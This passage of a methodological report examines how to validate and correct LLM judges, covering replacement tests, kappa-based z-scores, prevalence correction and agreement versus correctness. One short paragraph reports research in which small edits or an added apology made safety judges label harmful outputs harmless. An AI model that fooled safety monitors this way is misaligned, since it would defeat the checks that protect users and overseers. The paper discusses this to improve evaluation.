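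Draws cancel out in the difference between ρ_H and ρ_J, so they don't inflate the winning rate in the same way. But a judge that draws nearly every time can hardly lose by more than ε. On SummEval's consistency criterion, the majority score was 5 for 89 percent of summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, since at least 89 percent of its results would be draws. Even if it lost all the rest, ρ_J would be only 0.11 below ρ_H, which is within the ε of 0.2.

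A milder version of this happened with Mistral 7B. On SummEval, it had the highest ρ of the six models but the lowest correlation with the human scores, at 0.12. It passed only on consistency, because it gave 5s about as often as the humans did, while the other models gave them to about 30 percent of summaries. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each record by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that every label has the same total weight. The weighting addresses the same problem as kappa's correction for skewed labels, and a study of rare harmful replies would need it.

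### A winning rate of 1.00

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used the test before relying on an LLM judge. They taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 how to question a chatbot's answers, then had 116 pupils, 40 of them untrained, each solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. GPT-4o scored the pupils' final answers as 0, 1 or 2. The researchers also had it rate the chatbot's answers to different prompts, to check that the prompts meant to be poor were poor.

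For each of these two jobs, humans rated a random sample of about 10 percent, and GPT-4o processed the rest only after it had met criteria set in advance. The winning rate was 1.00 on both, so GPT-4o passed against every human rater. Clerc and colleagues also compared Krippendorff's alpha with and without GPT-4o among the raters. This is better validation than citing another study's agreement rate, because the criteria were fixed first and the sample was drawn at random from the study's own answers.

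Even so, how much the winning rate of 1.00 shows depends on the margin, ε, and the number of raters, which the paper gives only in its supplement. The test used ten percent of the pupils' answers, or about 70. With three raters, an ε of 0.2 and draws on three-quarters of those answers, GPT-4o could get a rate of 1.00 even if its losses to each rater exceeded its wins by about 8 percent of the answers. With an ε of 0.1, it would have to win slightly more often than it lost.

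The study's main result for the final answers was also small compared with a single scoring error. Trained pupils averaged 11.38 out of 20 and the others 10.29. One rubric step on one answer is worth 1.67 points, so the gap was about two-thirds of a step over six answers. Random errors would mostly cancel in those averages, but a tendency to give higher marks to the way trained pupils wrote would not, and a winning rate calculated over both groups together wouldn't reveal it.

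### Choosing the margin and the raters

The choice of ε can determine whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. When they varied ε for four of the models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and they failed on every dataset except the restaurant star ratings with ε below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues consider 0.05 to 0.3 the effective range.

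That range shows where the test separates models from 2024, not how much error is acceptable in a study. Suppose the rest of a panel is always right about a yes/no question, an expert is right on 95 percent of records, and the judge is right on 76 percent. The 19-point gap is within a margin of 0.2, so the judge would pass with enough records. Experts get the widest margin because they are expensive and hard to match, but researchers often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences, which is a reason for a narrow margin. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the grounds for choosing ε, and they accept any value that researchers can justify, but adopting 0.2 without giving a reason doesn't justify it.

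A small panel causes a separate problem. With three raters, ω can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and one unusual rater can move the judge from one value to the next. Adding records gives each test more power, but the three raters may still be unrepresentative. The t-test treats the records as a sample from a larger set and the raters as fixed, so a pass applies to those raters and is little evidence that the judge could replace a fourth person with different habits.

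### The z-score in *Judge's Verdict*

*Judge's Verdict* uses a different test, where the variation among the humans sets the margin. It covers 54 LLM judges and 1,994 answers, mostly to questions about documents. Three experts and each judge compared every answer with a correct one and scored it on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for partial answers.

A judge first needs a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges reached that. The next step takes the judge's average kappa with the three humans, subtracts the humans' average kappa with each other, and divides by the standard deviation of the human kappas:

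z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Twenty-three judges had z between −1 and 1, which counts as human-like. Another four had z above 1, which the paper calls super-consistent, so 27 judges passed.

The correlation filter made no difference to the result. All 18 judges it removed had z-scores below −2, so they would have failed the second step anyway.

Both kappas are between individuals, so the comparison is fair, but σ_human is a weak part of the test. Three raters form only three pairs, so σ_human is the spread of three numbers. It isn't a standard error, and it wouldn't shrink towards zero with more records. A careless rater can also make the test easier to pass. If all three pairs had a kappa of 0.80, σ_human would be zero and a judge at 0.79 would fail. If one rater were careless and the kappas were 0.90, 0.75 and 0.75, the average would still be 0.80, but σ_human would be 0.07 and a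 judge at 0.73 would pass.

The published z-scores also don't match the stated human average of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that average, but a z-score of +0.61. Qwen3 30B has a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78. The paper says the human average varies with the judge in the group, but its formula uses only the pairs of humans, which adding a judge shouldn't change. The z-scores imply that σ_human was between about 0.02 and 0.03. With that spread and a fixed average of 0.801, only about 12 to 16 judges would pass instead of 27, and none would be super-consistent.

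The number of judges that pass also depends on the cutoff. By the paper's count, 18 pass if human-like means within half a standard deviation, and 33 pass if it means within 1.96.

The super-consistent judges agreed with individual humans slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. The paper says these judges may be more reliable than a single person, or may miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ, and that its data can't show which. The difference could also be sampling error, since the highest kappa, 0.813, was only 0.012 above the human average, and a kappa near 0.8 from 2,000 records has a margin of error of roughly 0.02.

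### No worse than the raters

Passing either test shows that a judge is comparable to particular humans, who may be poor raters. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, a judge exactly as noisy as the humans passed with fewer than 50 records when ε was 0.2. Noisy raters usually make the test harder to pass, because results vary more and the judge needs more records. But they can make it easier when there are many possible labels, because the judge and the held-out human often both disagree with everyone else, which counts as a draw. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the humans agree with each other, and to use an ε of at most 0.1 when that agreement is low.

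The best possible judge under their test always gives the majority label, or the mean score on a numerical scale. They prove that such a judge has an average advantage probability of 1. If the majority is wrong about a record, a judge that gives the right answer loses to the humans who share the mistake.

Researchers who have one trusted expert can use a version of the test that compares how closely the judge and cheaper raters each match the expert. The expert is a better reference, but the judge would still look good if the comparison raters were weak.

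When the right answers are known, Calderon and colleagues replace the remaining humans with the correct labels and set ε to zero, so the judge must be significantly more accurate than a person to beat that person. They still count how many people the judge beats instead of comparing it with the human average. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

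## What different uses require of a judge

A judge that passes a replacement test still makes mistakes, and how many a project can tolerate depends on how it uses the verdicts. Most projects use a judge to rank systems by average score, to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, or to decide what to do about a single record. A judge with an agreement of 0.84 can be good enough to rank two systems and still produce a violation rate nearly four times the true rate.

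### Ranking systems

Suppose a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect and is right about 84 percent of the correct answers and 84 percent of the incorrect ones. System A answers 70 percent of questions correctly and system B 60 percent. The judge passes 63.6 percent of A's answers (0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16) and 56.8 percent of B's. Both scores are wrong and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.8, but A is still ahead. A would stay ahead with any judge that is better than chance and has the same error rates on both systems. The smaller gap only means researchers need a little over twice as many answers to detect it.

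A judge can rank two systems in the wrong order if its errors depend on the system. For example, a judge that mislabels 16 of 100 answers from each system agrees with humans on 84 percent of the answers from both. On A it wrongly fails eight answers and wrongly passes eight, so A's score stays at 70. On B it wrongly fails two and wrongly passes 14, so B's score rises from 60 to 72. B then ranks above A even though it is worse, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

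Averaging cancels random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a judge's scores on a 1-to-5 scale have a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and the judge also adds 0.2 points to one system's answers because they are longer. Averaged over 400 answers, the random error shrinks to about 0.05 points, but the 0.2 remains. This bias is hard to detect by comparing scores on single records, because adding 0.2 to a random error of one point increases the typical error by only 2 percent. A record-level check therefore mostly measures random error, which matters less than systematic error for ranking systems.

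Measurement theory treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on LLM judges has neglected validity and concentrated on reliability, for example by testing whether a judge repeats its verdict or reacts to small changes in the prompt.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two LLM judges ranked a pair of models in the wrong order. On the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a researcher without the answer key would have reported a significant win for the wrong model. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One judge was a Gemma model, so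 favouritism towards its own family can't explain this.

### Modelling the judge's biases

Favouritism of that kind does occur, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* says that judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family, and can also prefer longer answers, certain styles or certain keywords. The institute's researchers propose measuring such biases in the same analysis that compares the systems. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, do this with a Bayesian regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The simplest version that compares two systems is

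φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

where φ is an underlying quality score, "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, and "system" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The regression also estimates the cutpoints that turn φ into a score from 1 to 10. Twice β₁ is then how much more generous the judge is than the human, and twice β₂ is how much better A is than B once the regression has allowed for who did the grading.

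Other terms can test for particular biases. A term for each combination of grader and system shows whether a judge favours systems from its own model family, and length can be another predictor. A term for each combination of grader and question shows whether the disagreement is concentrated on a few questions.

An example from Dubois and colleagues shows why an agreement score isn't enough. Krippendorff's alpha between the graders is below zero, which would normally rule the judge out. The regression shows that the judge scores consistently lower than the humans but doesn't treat particular questions differently. When they remove each grader's average severity, alpha rises substantially. A judge like this could rank systems well, while another with the same alpha might be scoring at random.

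All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so the examples show that the method can find a bias, but not how large the biases of real judges are. The method also depends on human scores, because a judge may give longer answers higher scores simply because they are better. The evidence of bias is that length raises the judge's scores more than it raises the humans'. Researchers therefore need some human scores for every system in the comparison, not just for one.

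### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

A rate is harder to estimate than a ranking because the size of the number matters. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's replies break a rule, and the judge errs on 16 percent of violations and 16 percent of non-violations. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 42 of the 50 violations and 152 of the 950 acceptable replies. Although it classifies 84 percent of the replies correctly, it reports a violation rate of 19.4 percent, and only 22 percent of its flags are right.

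| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 19.4% | 22% |
| 20% | 29.6% | 57% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 84% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 95% |

This judge is equally likely to mislabel an acceptable reply or a violation, and its mistakes on single replies may be entirely random. The reported rate is still too high because there are 19 times as many acceptable replies as violations, so false alarms far outnumber misses. Most of an improvement would also be hidden. If the developers halved the true rate to 2.5 percent, the reported rate would fall only from 19.4 to 17.7 percent.

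Something similar happened in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory. On 855 records, its judge caught 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality but also flagged 95 records that contained none. Agreement was 89 percent, but counting every flag as a breach would raise the breach rate from 7.3 percent to 18.2 percent.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged false ones, while ChatGPT did the reverse. In one setting, Fanar missed about twenty violations for each one it wrongly flagged.

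### Correcting the rate

The judge's two error rates are enough to undo the distortion. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of violations that the judge flags (its sensitivity), and c the share of non-violations that it leaves unflagged (its specificity). The flags consist of true and false alarms, so the reported rate is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

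In the example, the formula gives (0.194 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.034 / 0.68 = 0.05, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In practice s and c are unknown. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set, which is a sample that both humans and the judge have labelled. The corrected rate then has three sources of uncertainty, and its variance is approximately

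[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of records that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-violations and violations in the calibration set. Running the judge on more records shrinks only the first term. The denominator magnifies all three terms, so much that the corrected rate is almost useless when the judge is close to chance. The published interval also adds a few imaginary records to each count, which makes it more accurate in small samples.

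Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test records and 200 calibration records. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the rate from human votes in 95 to 99 percent of trials. But these intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which made them not very informative.

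### How many human labels the correction needs

Anyone who has human labels for a calibration set could also ignore the judge and count the violations in those labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than this count, assuming the judge can label unlimited records. If both error rates are equal, the judge has to be right at least 85.4 percent of the time, and that is enough only when the true violation rate is 50 percent. A judge that is right 84 percent of the time falls just short of that minimum, so it doesn't do better at any true rate. For a true rate of 5 percent, it would need to be right about 96 percent of the time.

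An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's rate over all records and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a random labelled sample. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its labels are poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise. The table applies the standard formulas to the 84 percent judge and a true rate of 5 percent.

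| Method | Human labels needed for a margin of one point |
|---|---|
| Correction from the two error rates | about 11,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | about 5,400 |
| Human labels alone | about 1,800 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | about 1,600 |

So for a single estimate of a rare behaviour, this judge saves at best about one human label in seven, and using the wrong method takes six times the work. But Lee and colleagues' correction can reuse the same calibration set when the violation rate changes from month to month, as long as the judge's error rates don't change. Prediction-powered inference and plain human counts would need new labels.

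That reuse is risky when the error rates change. The published figures for *Remembering More, Risking More* imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 17 percent of acceptable records in a medical dataset, 29 percent in one about a university registrar and 1 percent in a collection of Enron emails. Using the error rates from the emails to correct the registrar dataset's rate would leave it almost unchanged.

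In Fiedler's biology comparison, applying one correction to both models made the error worse. Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead, but the correction increased its apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. Correcting each model separately gave intervals about 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends publishing s + c − 1 for each system and the difference between systems, and weakening the claim when s + c − 1 is small or the difference is large. If something measurable, such as answer length, causes the difference, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then averaging.

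Pinterest has used LLM labels to measure violations of its content policies every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) shows that false alarms dominate when violations are rare. If one item in a thousand breaks a policy and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand, about half its detections are false. The company therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the false-alarm rate is more than eight-tenths of the measured rate.

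*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, reports the uncorrected estimate as its main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. That is reasonable when the calibration set is small, as long as readers see both.

### Deciding about single records

The correction recovers the 5 percent violation rate but doesn't identify which 152 of the 194 flags are wrong. A decision about a single reply depends on the chance that its flag is right, which in turn depends on how rare violations are.

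*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violent crime, expresses this as how many times more likely a tool is to flag a true case than any other case. For half the flags to be right, this ratio has to be at least 99 when 1 percent of cases are true, and at least 19 when 5 percent are. The 84 percent judge has a ratio of 0.84 / 0.16, or 5.25.

Whether 22 percent is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. The judge is useful if a person reviews each flagged reply. The reviewer finds 42 violations in 194 replies, or one in every 4.6, compared with one in 20 when reading at random. Eight violations remain among the 806 replies that nobody reads. If each flag automatically suspends a user's account, about four in five suspensions are wrong. The judge's agreement with humans is the same in both cases, so no agreement threshold could approve one use and reject the other.

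### Agreement and correctness

So far this report has treated the human label as the truth. When a question has a right answer, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still fail on the questions where its help would be most valuable. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,200 responses from six models. Of these, 960 answered business and finance questions written by financial professionals, and 240 answered corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three experts with access to a reference answer graded each response, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14 percent of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

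Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because they had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the experts on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response.

| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had got right | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
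| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, it was excellent on questions it could answer and very poor on the others. If it could answer about three quarters of the questions in a benchmark, its overall kappa would be near 0.68, ignoring ties. With balanced labels, that corresponds to an agreement of 0.84, and you couldn't tell from that figure that the judge was very poor on about a quarter of the questions.

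The judges are models from 2024, and current models can answer far more of these questions. But researchers test the strongest systems on questions that are hard for every model, including the judge, so the same weakness remains on harder questions.

A correct reference answer removes most of the problem. With a human-written reference, even a small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o judging without a reference. Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a human wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached a kappa of 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-verified answers, 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. Unverified references are risky, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied for mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. Checking references takes expert time, but a checked answer can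 be reused for every system that answers the question.

These experts were marking correctness, so agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right. Agreeing with people's preferences is weaker evidence that a judge is right, since the judge and the people may both favor a fluent wrong answer. This is one reason Chehbouni and colleagues consider a correlation with human ratings insufficient. They also ask for other kinds of validity, such as discriminant validity, which a judge lacks if its score for one quality also reflects another.

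Their example is fluency in SummEval. The human raters received a definition of fluency based on well-written, grammatical sentences and scored five summaries side by side. Three later papers tested judges against those ratings with different instructions. One wrote its own definition, which added spelling and word choice, and used a three-point scale. Another kept the original definition but called low fluency "disfluency", a term for a difficulty with speech. The third gave no definition and asked the judge to choose between two summaries or give a score from 1 to 10. A correlation with the human scores may then be poor evidence that a judge measures fluency as the raters understood it.

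Safety judges are a more worrying example. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which small changes to harmful outputs led a judge to label up to 100 percent of them harmless, and other research in which adding an apology could have a similar effect. High agreement with humans on ordinary texts does not protect a judge against texts written to fool it. Much of the critique also applies to human ratings, so it is a better argument against relying on agreement alone than for returning to human raters.

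### How far agreement varies between tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on one dataset, but its average over the datasets with category labels was 0.28.

| Dataset | GPT-4o's kappa | One human with the pooled label |
|---|---|---|
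| LLMBar-natural, following instructions | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS, factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar-adversarial, following instructions | 0.58 | – |
| Inferential strategies, types of reasoning | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Medical-safety | 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990, safety of conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The two LLMBar datasets contain the same kind of question, so even an agreement figure for the right task may not hold on harder examples of it. The safety results partly reflect refusals. When a model gave no valid verdict, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random one, which pulls kappa towards zero. But random verdicts can't account for GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24, which means the model disagreed with the raters more often than chance would predict.

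On graded scores, all the models correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed with people more on human-written text than on model-generated text, which is what LLM judges mostly assess. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge on each task before using it.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports a figure of 0.84, which hides a wide range. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The study compared the students' average scores with the models' using an intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike Pearson's r, falls if one group is consistently stricter. The ICC was 0.840 on the scale of 0 to 100.

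| Benchmark | ICC | Average distance between models and students |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.840 | 11.5 points |
| STS-B, similarity of sentences | 0.928 | 8.7 points |
| MoralChoice, moral judgments | 0.857 | 9.7 points |
| ToxiGen, toxic language | 0.834 | 15.2 points |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.567 | 9.7 points |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness | 0.476 | 16.2 points |
| MT-Bench, open-ended answers | 0.470 | 9.2 points |

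The models' scores were almost as close to the students' on MT-Bench as on STS-B, so the low ICC on MT-Bench (0.470) probably comes from scores that varied little from answer to answer. That low ICC is a concern for anyone who wants to rank MT-Bench answers. ToxiGen is more of a concern for someone who removes every text with a toxicity score above 50, because the models' scores there are typically 15 points from the students', even though the ICC is good.

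The scale also made a difference, with an overall ICC of 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The study recommends 0 to 5, but 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench, and with 25 items per benchmark, some of the differences between scales are probably noise. The gaps between benchmarks are much larger. The 0.840 is for an average of six models, which individually ranged from 0.624 for DeepSeek to 0.810 for GPT-4o.

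### The case for using a judge

Despite these problems, some measurements are practical only with an LLM judge. Dobi and colleagues report that LLM labelling cut Pinterest's costs more than tenfold and was about 15 times faster than human review, with decisions of comparable quality. This let Pinterest measure daily, whereas earlier studies had been infrequent. Even Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges are generally cheaper than people, though they object that the usual comparison leaves out harm to crowd workers and the environment.

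An LLM judge also makes it easier to repeat an evaluation, which was Chiang and Lee's original reason for trying one. With the same model and prompt, researchers can grade last year's outputs alongside this year's. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that companies can retrain or withdraw a proprietary model, which would make later comparisons invalid. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and in that study Llama 3.1 70B matched GPT-4o's average kappa.

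Detecting large differences between systems is the safest use of a judge. If a judge mislabels 16 percent of each system's answers, each score can be off by at most 16 points, so the judge can't reverse a true gap of more than 32 points, however biased it is. The error in the gap is usually much smaller, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel. With about 300 human-labelled answers from each system, a team can estimate each score's net error to within roughly 4.5 points. If it finds net errors near zero, it can trust a 15-point lead from this judge, but it would need many more labels to trust a two-point lead.
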